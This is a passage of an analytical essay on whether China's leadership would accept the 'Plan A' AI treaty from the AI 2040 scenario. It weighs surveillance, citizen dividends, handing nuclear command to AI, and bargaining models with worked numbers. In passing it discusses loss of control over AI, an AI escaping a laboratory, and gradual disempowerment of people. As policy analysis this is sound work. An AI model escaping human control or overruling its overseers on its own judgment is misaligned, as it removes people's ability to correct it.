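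The companies that won facial-recognition contracts also gained, producing about 49 percent more software products over the next two years, including some for commercial customers. The economists concluded that repression and innovation can support each other, contrary to the common hope that autocracy will hold back a country's technology.

The study is limited as evidence about a treaty. The economists could not directly measure how much unrest the technology prevented, and news reports miss protests that censors suppress. Facial recognition also only identifies people in a street, while the AI in Plan A could read and summarise what a whole country asks its assistants. Still, if finding protesters after they gather helps the party, finding them while they are still planning probably would too. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would be extremely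 effective in "internal political struggles".

### Many companies at the frontier

The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier, so that no single one can dominate. In a democracy this should spread power, but in China it might help the party, because ten AI companies that each need chips and a licence are easier to manage than one that the country cannot do without. The party distrusts companies that become too important. In November 2020, regulators halted the initial public offering of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to begin.

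Chinese users would get more choice, but only among companies that obey the same censors. The rulers would give up the option of a single secret national project. Losing that option would matter most to anyone who hoped to run the project, though a leader who worried about a rival controlling it might welcome the loss.

### Whose million dollars?

The objection's figures for suddenly rich citizens appear to be for Americans. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario as saying that most of the fees from computing and robot permits go "to all American adults". It reports payments of $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives somewhat different numbers, but both accounts describe a payment by the American government. In the scenario, the United States also sends an average of $1,200 a year to each of some four billion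 adults abroad, rising to $10,000 by 2035. These payments exclude China, which is "experiencing a similar AI wealth boom" of its own.

An economic boom in China would not necessarily make Chinese households rich. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which the world economy and the average human's real wealth both grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. But an average can rise 200-fold even if a few people receive nearly all of the increase. If, for illustration, China's economy also grew 200-fold and the party-state kept nine tenths of the gain, households would be more than 20 times as rich as before. The party-state would still command about 90 percent of the country's resources, and the balance of power would have moved towards China's rulers.

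In Plan A, the money for the dividend passes through the government first. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* describes governments auctioning permits for scarce computing and robot capacity and paying citizens out of the proceeds. If Beijing ran such auctions, it would have an enormous income that did not depend on taxing wages. According to 80,000 Hours, countries would also use tradable computing permits to limit their growth to one doubling a year. This limit would help China's rulers by preventing the United States from growing much faster than China.

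Xi might not want to pay out the proceeds in any case. Bloomberg's *Xi's AI Nightmare Is an Out-of-Control Welfare State* (2026) reports that he resisted giving households cash even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many other governments did. He feared setting a precedent that could backfire on the party and himself, and in December 2021 he criticised countries that had "embraced populism". So an objection that assumes Plan A would make the average Chinese citizen rich also assumes that Xi, or his successor, would adopt a policy Xi has long opposed.

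He may have little choice. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037. If China went the same way, hundreds of millions of people would need an income, and refusing them one would threaten the party much more directly than paying them. He could still support them with free flats and medical care instead of money they could spend on a lawyer or a plane ticket.

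### Money that frees people and money that ties them down

Income that people can keep and use as they like weakens a government's hold on them. A woman with ten years of savings can quit a state job, support a relative who has angered the authorities or leave the country. If she received a payment worth a million dollars each year, she could gain that freedom by saving part of a single payment. So even if such payments made people dependent at first, that dependence might not last long.

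But the government can design payments that people cannot save. In October 2020, Shenzhen gave 50,000 residents 200 yuan each in a digital version of China's currency, to test the currency and encourage shopping. Any money left unspent after a week disappeared. A government that paid most of its citizens' income this way could decide where they spent it and cut off anyone who caused trouble.

Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* argues that a public investment fund, or shares owned directly by citizens, would "unambiguously" give people more control than a basic income would. It also considers giving each citizen some productive equipment with a kill switch, so that nobody else could simply take it. But a public fund run by a one-party state might give citizens much less control than one run by voters. The Communist Party seems very unlikely to give citizens kill switches, and if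 it paid a dividend at all, it would probably prefer one it could stop.

### When rulers no longer need workers or soldiers

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 work by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares advanced AI to oil to explain why rulers might not share the wealth. A government funded by taxes on its people's work has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen when they threaten to stop working. A government funded by oil has less reason to do so, because its income depends on controlling the oil fields. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace most workers would put every government and large company in the same position as the oil-funded government.

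*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state together. People influence these systems partly because the systems depend on them as workers, consumers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, people have less influence, even if no AI ever rebels. Kokotajlo shares this worry, and said in the 80,000 Hours interview that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

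The party would gain from replacing soldiers with robots that obey a single chain of command, because robots would not refuse orders on moral grounds. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in the capital. The party found other commanders, but it has worried about the army's loyalty ever since. If it had had such robots then, the protesters would have lost the protection that a soldier's refusal can provide, which no income could replace.

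The comparison with oil has exceptions. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it shares the income through a public fund. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos spent oil money on schools and hospitals while he was fighting a rebellion. An autocrat who fears an uprising may share wealth even when he doesn't need anyone's labour. But if AI surveillance makes uprisings easier to prevent, as *AI-tocracy* suggests, it also reduces that fear.

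A treaty that kept human labour valuable for longer would protect Chinese citizens' bargaining power, which the rulers might see as a drawback. Plan A would do little to protect it, because it pauses AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI can already do almost every job. Workers would lose their leverage only a few years later than in an unrestricted race. The rulers could then have an economy that hardly needed their citizens, without yet having to live with AI far cleverer than they are. The effect on their power over the population would be close to the opposite of the one feared in the objection.

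The rest of the ruling elite should be less comfortable with AI than the leader is. Most of the party's roughly 100 million members are not rulers, and many do administrative work that AI could do. If the leader no longer needs provincial officials to collect taxes or generals to command men, he can keep power with a smaller winning coalition, and the people he drops from it lose their share. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that if AI runs the ministries, the leader may go on giving orders without understanding what happens to them, so he too has some reason to want a delay.

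Ideas are harder to control than payments. Kokotajlo expects that by 2037 the political factions of the 2020s will have been "totally destroyed and rebuilt" and many ideologies will have withered away. If he is right, the Communist Party might govern a rich, well-monitored population that no longer cares about anything the party stands for.

### Handing the last word to AI

Plan A gives AI what Astral Codex Ten calls the sovereignty layer of government in 2040, once researchers are very sure that AI is trustworthy. China's leader would still decide everyday policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone who had seized power in a coup. The party, which has insisted since Mao's time that it commands the army, would have to let an AI overrule it.

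A leader who fears a coup might find this attractive. His colleagues might not, because when the rules provide no way to remove a leader or his faction, a sudden arrest is one of the few options left. In October 1976, a month after Mao's death, Hua Guofeng and his allies had Mao's widow and three of her associates arrested at night and took control of the party. An AI that guarded the government against coups would have had to decide whether those arrests were a coup, and its decision would have depended on the values its makers had given it. In Astral Codex Ten's account, each country may put its own values into its AIs, so Beijing could try to build one loyal to the party, or to a single man.

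This term should matter least in 2029, since the rulers could sign then and refuse the handover eleven years later. But a leader who expected to be pressured into the handover, perhaps after his country had grown dependent on AI, might want to settle the question before signing.

### What a halt would do instead

An indefinite halt would affect the rulers differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, published a draft agreement for such a halt in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than the largest models of the time had used. It would also move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. At $40,000 each, 16 H100s would cost $640,000, and a university department might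 own that many. The draft also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

The party would have to police its own scientists rather than publish their work, and it is more used to policing. The draft allows people to keep using existing AI, so the party could keep its surveillance cameras and censorship software. China would probably still need most of its workers and soldiers.

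A halt is therefore less disruptive than Plan A for rulers who mainly want to keep their power. But a party that has promised technological strength would have to explain the halt. A ruler who thought AI would soon free him from depending on anyone would also find it hard to accept, though a more cautious ruler might find it easier.

Under Plan A, China's rulers would mainly lose secrecy and freedom of action towards the United States, but several of the terms would increase their power over Chinese citizens. In the table, an asterisk marks a judgement. The other entries follow directly from the terms as the scenario or its critics describe them.

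| Term of Plan A | Citizens | Ruling elite | The leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspectors | Little change* | Lose secrecy, above all the army and security services* | Loses secrecy, gains a check on subordinates* |
| Published research | Learn how companies train AI | Gain American methods, face embarrassment over censorship* | Same as the elite* |
| Joint control of chips | Little change for households | Lose freedom to expand production | Gains licences to grant or refuse* |
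| Computing power a rival can disable | Risk losing income and services suddenly* | Risk unrest and economic collapse* | Risks being blamed and removed* |
| Ban on advanced open-weight models | Lose private use of the best models | Gain control, lose some influence abroad* | Gains control* |
| Government access to AI use | Lose privacy | Gain power over citizens, lose their own privacy* | Gains power over both* |
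| Several companies at the frontier | More choice, same censors* | Lose the option of one secret national project* | Faces no single dominant company* |
| Very fast growth | Richer if the state shares, but lose jobs and leverage* | More revenue, but many become dispensable* | More revenue, needs fewer supporters* |
| Income paid to citizens | Freer if they can save it, dependent if they cannot* | Gain a means of control if they can stop payments* | Same, but fears setting a precedent |
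| Handover to AI in 2040 | Safer if the AI is trustworthy* | Lose a last resort against a bad leader* | Gains protection from coups*, loses sole command of nuclear weapons |

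## When do rulers refuse a deal that would enrich their country?

Plan A would weaken China's rulers in some ways and strengthen them in others, so whether they would sign depends on how they weigh a richer country against weaker control over it. Economists and political scientists have modelled that choice to explain why some countries stayed poor and others went to war. None of their models concerns AI, so anyone who applies them to a treaty must adapt them and invent the figures.

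### Why nobody can simply pay the rulers to agree

Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage to the laundry next door, and a filter costs $40. If the law forbids the smoke, the factory buys the filter. If the law allows it, the laundry can offer the factory $60 to install one, and both are better off. This argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. As long as bargaining is easy and contracts can be enforced, the factory installs the filter whether or not the law allows the smoke.

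The political Coase theorem applies the same reasoning to governments. If a reform would make citizens 50 richer and cost the rulers 10, the citizens could pay the rulers 20 and everyone would gain. If the theorem held, rulers would never block a change that makes the country richer. They often do, and Daron Acemoglu tried to explain why in a 2003 article, *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* He later shared the Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awards the prize, describes their research question as why poor countries do not simply copy what rich ones have done.

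Acemoglu attributes the refusal to a commitment problem like the one between Xi and his generals: no court can force a state to keep its side of a bargain. If the citizens pay first, the rulers still have the power to keep the money and block the reform. If the rulers give up power first, their replacements can stop paying. Paying in instalments only postpones the problem until the rulers lose their last means of enforcing payment.

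In the model, rulers accept a change that would enrich their country if they expect to stay in power, because they can take a share of the gains. If the change would remove them from power, they may turn down even a very large gain.

Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler, got about as good a guarantee as a departing dictator can hope for. He kept command of the army for eight years after leaving the presidency in 1990, and the constitution then gave him a Senate seat for life. But British police arrested him in London in October 1998, seven months after he gave up his command, and Chile's courts later stripped him of his immunity.

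*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, found that players bargaining with unequal power reached better outcomes when they had more ways to bind themselves. This held even when only some players could make binding promises, and even when using those promises required shifting power between players. The players didn't risk prison if a promise failed, so the experiment probably understates how cautious a real ruler would be.

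A Chinese official who doubts that the party would survive Plan A therefore has little reason to be reassured by the size of the country's gains. But the model doesn't predict whether the party would survive. It only explains why, if the treaty takes power away, money is a poor substitute for it.

### Secure rulers, weak rulers and those in between

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, asked which rulers block change. In their model, a ruler decides whether to allow a new technology or institution that would multiply the country's output by α. He takes a fixed share of output in tax while in power and gets nothing once someone replaces him. The change costs him no money, but it may make him easier to overthrow, for example by enriching a rival group or upsetting his military planning. A ruler who knows which provinces are rebellious can post his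 troops there, but after a railway is built, trouble could start anywhere and he has to spread his troops thinly.

Citizens then decide whether to replace him. A newcomer would always allow the change, so a ruler who blocks it gives them a reason to do so. In the model, his chance of keeping power is ½ + µ if he allows the change and ½ + γµ − (α − 1) if he blocks it, with both capped at 0 and 1. Here µ is his advantage over rivals, which is γ times as large when nothing changes, and α − 1 is the growth that citizens miss out on if he blocks the change. He allows the change if his chance of keeping power with it, multiplied by α, is at least as large as his chance without it.

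The table uses invented numbers, with a change that raises output by 10 percent (α = 1.1) and a γ of 2.

| Ruler's advantage (µ) | Keeps power if he allows the change | Keeps power if he blocks it | Value of allowing | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Allows |
| 0.2 | 70% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.80 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Allows |

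A weak ruler allows the change because citizens would probably throw him out for blocking it. A very secure ruler allows it because he has nothing to fear from it and collects more tax. Only a ruler between these extremes has reason to block it, because he has power worth protecting and enough rivals to worry about losing it.

A foreign threat can change his mind. Suppose a neighbour has a 20 percent chance of conquering the country if it stays backward and a 12 percent chance if it modernises. For the ruler in the middle row, allowing the change is now worth 0.77 × 0.88, or about 0.68, and blocking it is worth 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64. He therefore builds the railway, even though it still makes his own people more likely to overthrow him.

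Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with two nineteenth-century empires. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and Austria got its first line only after he died in 1835. In Russia, Tsar Nicholas I allowed a single line in thirty years. After Russia lost the Crimean War, his successor built railways and freed the serfs because he thought Russia's backwardness put it in danger. Industry did bring the upheaval that earlier rulers had feared, with unrest in the cities and a revolution in 1905.

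British landowners did not resist industry, even though it reduced the value of their land. They kept their political power for a long time, partly through the House of Lords. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude from this that elites mind losing power more than losing money. Japan's rulers began to modernise after an American fleet arrived in 1853. They left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government, and their new constitution reserved most of the upper house for the elite. The Chinese Communist Party might try something similar by licensing a few AI companies whose owners it trusts.

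These cases are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody measured how secure Francis felt, and someone who already knows he blocked the railway can easily classify him as moderately secure. Acemoglu and Robinson call their own readings speculative and ask for proper measures of political competition.

It is also hard to place China's rulers in this model. No opposition party can challenge them and they control the army, which suggests a very high µ. But Xi keeps purging generals, and he may feel much less secure than he looks. The model's prediction depends on the rulers' own estimate of their security. If they feel confident, they would accept an enriching treaty, but if they expect trouble, they might not.

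The prediction could reverse for an AI treaty. Refusing the railway left Francis's Austria roughly as it was, but if China's rulers refused a treaty, the AI race would continue and bring them the disruptive technology anyway, perhaps sooner. Rulers who fear upheaval might therefore sign to avoid it. If Europe's governments had been able to agree not to build railways, and to verify compliance, Francis would have had strong reason to join, since the agreement would also have removed the foreign threat that later pushed Russia to modernise. An indefinite halt to AI would be much like that agreement. Plan A is closer to a treaty under which everyone builds railways at an agreed speed, subject to foreign inspection.

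### The leader's share of gains and losses

Rulers who are certain to stay in power may still act against their country's interest, because their share of its gains can differ from their share of its losses. Jackson and Morelli call the ratio of the first share to the second "political bias". In one of their examples, two countries with a wealth of 100 each have an even chance of winning a war. The war destroys a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's original wealth. An attacker can expect to gain 20 (half of 40) and lose 30 (the 10 destroyed plus half of 40). The country should stay at peace, but a leader with a political bias above 1.5 would attack.

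For a treaty, the ratio is the leader's share of the treaty's gains divided by his share of its losses. Suppose a treaty would bring China gains of 60 and losses of 10. A leader who received 1 percent of the gains and bore 10 percent of the losses would get 0.6 and give up 1, so he would refuse. His ratio is one tenth, and with these gains and losses he would sign only if it were above one sixth. A leader with a very high ratio could sign a treaty that was bad for China, such as one that hurt the economy but gave him control of every chip in the country.

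In Jackson and Morelli's model, one country can always pay the other enough to prevent a war if neither leader is biased and treaties are binding. If treaties are not binding, a large payment can cause the war it was meant to prevent. In another example, two countries have a wealth of 100 each, and one has a leader with a ratio of 4. A payment of 8 barely affects his chance of winning and gives him more to lose, so he stays at peace. A payment of 10 raises his chance of winning from a half to three quarters, so he takes the money and attacks. An American government that offered China advanced chips in return for signing would run the same risk, because China could use the chips to race.

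A country may even gain from having a biased leader. In the example with the threshold of 1.5, a leader with a ratio of 3 who faces an unbiased one avoids war and receives a payment of 10, but two leaders with ratios of 3 fight. China's negotiators could similarly get better terms by convincing the Americans that the treaty would be terrible for the party, whether or not the negotiators believed it. Foreign analysts should therefore be careful with official complaints that a treaty threatens the party's rule, since they are useful in bargaining.

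### Small coalitions and private rewards

Selectorate theory, set out by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains why a leader might care little about gains that go to everyone. A leader can win over his coalition with private rewards that only its members get or with public goods for the whole country.

A hypothetical leader has a billion yuan, which he can either spend on cleaning the air, worth 1,000 yuan to each citizen, or hand out to his supporters. If he needs 400 supporters, he can give each of them 2.5 million yuan, and they would all prefer the money. If he needs 40 million, each would get only 25 yuan, so he does better by cleaning the air. The theory therefore predicts that leaders with small coalitions will neglect public goods.

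Many of a treaty's benefits to China would be public goods, such as a lower risk of an AI disaster. The losses would fall heavily on a few people near the top, such as generals with secret computing programmes. A leader with a small coalition seems likely to refuse such a treaty unless it also gives him something to hand out, like chip licences, or his supporters fear an AI disaster themselves. If they thought uncontrolled AI might kill them along with everyone else, they would value protection from it more than any contract, and even a leader with only 400 supporters would have good reason to provide it.

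The theory also implies that such a leader could disappoint his supporters without losing them. According to *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (2020), when the selectorate is large, supporters stay loyal because they fear being left out of the next coalition. In China, a few hundred people at the top could be replaced from a party of roughly 100 million. A general who dislikes foreign inspectors may still prefer Xi, who has already included him, to a challenger who has so many others to choose from.

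China is one of the main problems for the theory. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, point out that the theory predicts a country like North Korea wherever the coalition is small. The book's data give China, Vietnam and North Korea the same scores for nearly the whole period, but China and Vietnam grew quickly and greatly reduced poverty while North Korea stayed poor.

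Their explanation starts with people outside the selectorate, who can revolt. The original theory left out revolution. A later version included it but did not allow for a government that combined more repression with more schools and roads. China's rulers did both. State firms laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001. When workers protested, the authorities often paid them the wages and pensions they were owed and arrested the organisers.

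The theory also assumes that everyone in the selectorate wants the same things, so only the size of the coalition matters. In Gallagher and Hanson's account, Deng Xiaoping changed who was in the coalition. He gave provincial officials a stake in economic reform and promoted those who favoured it, while the party began to judge local officials by growth and foreign investment. The coalition stayed about as small as before, but more of its members gained when the country did. A leader who wanted an AI treaty could likewise try promoting officials whose careers would benefit from one.

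Gallagher and Hanson went further in a 2015 article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, which calls selectorate theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. They doubted that the concepts of the selectorate and the winning coalition mean much where formal rules for changing leaders are missing or don't matter. They also thought the book had measured the size of both groups badly, undermining its findings about how long rulers survive. The theory's prediction from coalition size alone has already failed for China. The part that is useful for thinking about an AI treaty is the idea that a leader compares what he can give his supporters with what a rival could give them.

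### When the elite signs

Parts of these models can be combined into one condition. The ruling elite signs if

pT × sT × WT ≥ (1 − q) × pN × sN × WN

T stands for the treaty and N for no treaty. W is the country's wealth, s is the elite's share of that wealth, and p is the elite's chance of keeping power. q is the chance that China loses the race to superintelligence and that this leaves the elite with nothing. The condition resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's for a ruler under foreign threat, but theirs includes the danger of invasion on both sides, while this version assumes that the treaty removes it.

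Suppose the elite gets a tenth of the country's wealth either way, and that wealth is 150 with a treaty and 100 without. The elite has a 60 percent chance of keeping power with the treaty. Without it, the chance is 95 percent if China doesn't lose the race, and q is the probability that China loses. The treaty is then worth 0.6 × 0.1 × 150 = 9 to the elite, and refusing is worth 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 × (1 − q) = 9.5(1 − q).

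If the elite sees no danger of losing the race, q is zero. Signing is then worth 9 to the elite and refusing is worth 9.5, so it refuses, even though the treaty would make the country 50 percent richer. But it signs once q is above about 5 percent. If the treaty left it with only a 30 percent chance of keeping power, signing would be worth 4.5, and it would sign only if q were above about 53 percent.

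The elite's share of wealth matters in the same way as its chance of keeping power, since the two are multiplied. Halving the share under the treaty from 0.1 to 0.05 would also raise the threshold to 53 percent. If the treaty instead raised the share to 0.12, the elite would sign even if it had no fear of losing the race, because its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 0.12 × 150 = 10.8.

The condition assumes that members of the elite get nothing once they lose power. Suppose instead they could count on a pension worth 2, a fifth of what they get in power without a treaty. At q = 0 the treaty would then be worth 9 + 0.4 × 2, or 9.8, and refusing would be worth 9.5 + 0.05 × 2, or 9.6, so they would sign. If they had only a 30 percent chance of keeping power under the treaty, the pension would have to be worth nearly 8. A fairly modest pension would therefore be enough in the first case if they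 could trust it. The difficulty, as in Acemoglu's argument about promises, is that they would depend on whoever removed them from power to pay it.

### The July disagreement in two numbers

In these terms, the July 2026 objection to *AI 2040* was that pT is low, and the reply was that q is high. If pT is 0.3 and q is 0.7, both the objection and the reply are right, and the elite signs because signing is worth 4.5 to it and refusing is worth 2.85. If pT is still 0.3 but q is 0.2, the elite refuses.

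With the other numbers unchanged, each ten-point drop in pT raises the q needed for the elite to sign by about 16 points. If pT is 50 percent, the elite signs if q is above 21 percent, and if pT is 40 percent, it signs if q is above 37 percent. If pT is 64 percent or higher, the elite signs even if it is sure that China won't lose the race. The new means of control in Plan A make a pT that high conceivable, in which case the objection would fail even without the reply.

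Both numbers have to be the rulers' own estimates. An American forecaster who puts q at 80 percent can't conclude that Beijing will sign if Chinese officials put q at 2 percent.

The July exchange left out a third number, pN, which can matter just as much. A value of 0.95 means the rulers expect to stay in power almost regardless of what an unrestricted AI race does to Chinese society. If they thought mass unemployment or a rival's secret AI project might bring them down even without a deal, pN would be lower. In the main example, the elite signs at q = 0 if pN is below 0.9. Talking about what the race would do inside China might therefore persuade Beijing more effectively than warning that America will win it.

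### What the condition leaves out

The condition treats power only as a way to get wealth, but some people want power for its own sake. Acemoglu and Robinson cover part of this in an extended version of their model, where rulers also receive a benefit that does not grow with the economy, such as the income Russian nobles received from serfs. Such benefits make rulers more likely to block change. If power itself is worth 10 to the elite, as much as the wealth it gets without a treaty, then the treaty is worth 0.6 × 25, or 15, and refusing is worth 0.95 × 20, or 19. The threshold therefore rises from 5 percent to 21 percent.

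The condition also assumes that twice as much wealth is twice as good. This implies that if the treaty made China ten times richer, the elite would sign even with a 10 percent chance of keeping power and no fear of America. Few people who already live in luxury would take that gamble. One way to allow for this is to use the square root of wealth, so that four times as much money is only twice as good. The elite in the gamble would then refuse unless q were above 67 percent.

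Caution can also favour the treaty. Losing the race might mean death, which most people consider worse than losing office. If the elite values losing the race at -5 instead of zero, the threshold at a pT of 0.3 falls from 53 percent to 34 percent.

Treaties can collapse too, and the scenario's own figure for Plan A, roughly 48 percent, is high. If a collapse put the elite back where it would have been without a treaty, the risk would not affect its decision, because it would be comparing the same two outcomes with less at stake. The risk matters if a collapse would leave the elite worse off than having no treaty, for example because inspectors have learned its military secrets or citizens have become used to more freedom. In the worst case, a collapse would leave the elite with nothing.

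| Change to the example | q needed if pT is 0.6 | q needed if pT is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 53% |
| Power is worth 10 in itself | 21% | 61% |
| Square root of wealth | 23% | 61% |
| 48 percent chance of a collapse that leaves the elite nothing | 51% | 75% |

All these changes make the elite harder to persuade, and the risk that the treaty collapses with ruinous results matters most. An elite that would sign a dependable treaty even if it saw only a small chance of losing the race might refuse a fragile one unless it thought it would probably lose.

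The condition also uses a single probability of keeping power for the whole elite, but its members may rate their chances differently. If Xi thought he had an 80 percent chance of keeping power under the treaty, he would sign even if he had no fear of America. Generals who put their own chance at 40 percent would want to sign only if they thought China had at least a 37 percent chance of losing the race.

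## What do China's leaders expect if there is no treaty?

The reply to the July objection works only if China's rulers think they are likely to lose. They must believe that China will still be behind when it matters, that a lead of some months would be decisive, and that the United States would use it against them. If they put the chances of these at 80, 40 and 70 percent (invented figures), they would estimate their overall chance of losing at about 22 percent. That would persuade an elite willing to sign at a 5 percent chance of losing, but not one that would sign only at 53 percent.

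### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, found that American companies built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

The gap looks tiny by other measures. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent by October.

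A Chinese model can score only slightly below an American one and still be many months behind. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, 6 percent less than the 154 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But OpenAI's o4-mini had reached 145 in April, more than seven months before DeepSeek. The percentage also depends on the index's zero point, which is arbitrary. A ruler who worries about losing a race should care more about the delay, because during that time a rival has tools he lacks.

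It is hard to tell whether the gap between Chinese and American models is growing. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and in 2026 Epoch AI found open-weight models only four months behind the best closed ones on average. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own tests (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Two assessments from late November point in opposite directions. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, while *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months. Ahmed cites export controls, immature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation, which means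 training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

If Chinese companies owe much of their rapid progress to distilling American models, they can follow American companies closely but will find it hard to overtake them, and they depend on what those companies choose to release. If an American company kept its best model for its own researchers, Chinese companies could not distill it, and public benchmarks would not show how far ahead the American company was.

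### The chips China did not buy

The American advantage in computing power is probably larger than the advantage in models, but most of the people who describe it have a policy to defend. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that China's own chips were "probably many years behind". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American government had tightened its limits that week, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Chinese academics are more hopeful in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They report that Chinese designs made up more than 41 percent of the AI chips shipped within China in 2025, and that DeepSeek's newest model could run on several Chinese chips. But they concede that private investment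 in AI, which excludes state money, is about 23 times as high in the United States.

China's behaviour in the chip market is better evidence of what its leaders expect than either account. By May 2026 the United States had reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or some 750,000 in total. The H200, made by Nvidia, is the best chip China may buy. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, and in November Bessent still saw few orders. President Trump attributed this to China's wish to develop its own chips. The Fudan academics instead blame the American conditions: Washington takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which makes Beijing worry about backdoors.

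Both explanations fit badly with a leadership that expects to lose everything within a few years. Rulers who thought a short delay could kill them would probably take the chips and worry about the backdoors later. But protecting China's own chip industry, even if it means losing some months now, makes sense for rulers who expect a contest lasting decades. *China's next five-year bet on AI* (Arcesati, 2026) describes self-reliance as Beijing's top goal and cites plans for up to 500 billion yuan in new subsidies for chipmakers.

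### Whether a few months would be decisive

A seven-month lead means little if AI keeps improving at a steady pace, but it could matter a great deal if AI takes over AI research. If research then went ten times as fast, and an American company reached that point seven months before its Chinese rival, the company would be 70 months further along, at the old pace of progress, by the time the rival got there. That is nearly six years.

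1a3orn doubts that China would consent to a treaty. In 1a3orn's view, China is a rising and confident power, and a few years is little time for it to conclude that only one of the most invasive deals in history can save it. 1a3orn also says that *AI 2027* had already assumed other people would come to share its authors' beliefs, and thinks its predictions suffered as a result. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, had conceded that China has less reason to sign if it catches up or sees no danger in being slightly behind. He thought he and 1a3orn probably disagreed only a little about whether China would catch up, since neither was confident.

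Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, doubts that the change will be so sudden. He argues that AI has improved very fast on tests but has changed the world much less than people would have guessed from the scores. He expects that in ten or twenty years, control over AI will matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does today. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that using AI to speed up AI research is itself a real-world effect, perhaps the most important one.

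The people who have thought hardest about this disagree, so a Chinese leader could listen to good advisers and still think sudden defeat is unlikely. He could also wait to see whether the speed-up came. If it did, he would have better evidence but might have only a few months to act on it.

### What the leaders have said about danger

Chinese leaders have warned about AI several times since the start of 2025. MIRI collected many of the quotations below. It campaigns for an international halt, so it has an interest in finding encouraging ones.

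In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted the United Nations to be at the centre of any rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang asked for a global framework "that has broad consensus as soon as possible", and China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". The plan's thirteen points cover computing power, data and development as well as safety. None of these texts proposed foreign inspectors or a ceiling on AI capabilities.

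Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 went further and raised a new concern, loss of control over AI. He wanted governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI "always under human control". Much of the rest repeated demands he had made in April 2025 for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials.

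China had already raised the idea of being able to stop AI in July 2023, when Zhang Jun, then its ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He was talking about keeping control of a system already in use, which a country can insist on while still building such systems as fast as it can.

These leaders describe accidents, misuse and uncontrolled machines as dangers to everyone. They do not say that American AI might bring down the Communist Party, and they would be unlikely to say so in public even if they believed it. A ruler who fears an uncontrolled AI has a reason to sign a treaty even if China is winning, because an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could kill him too. The July reply relied on fear of defeat, but there is more public evidence for fear of an accident. That evidence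 does not show how strong the fear is.

### General AI or AI in every factory

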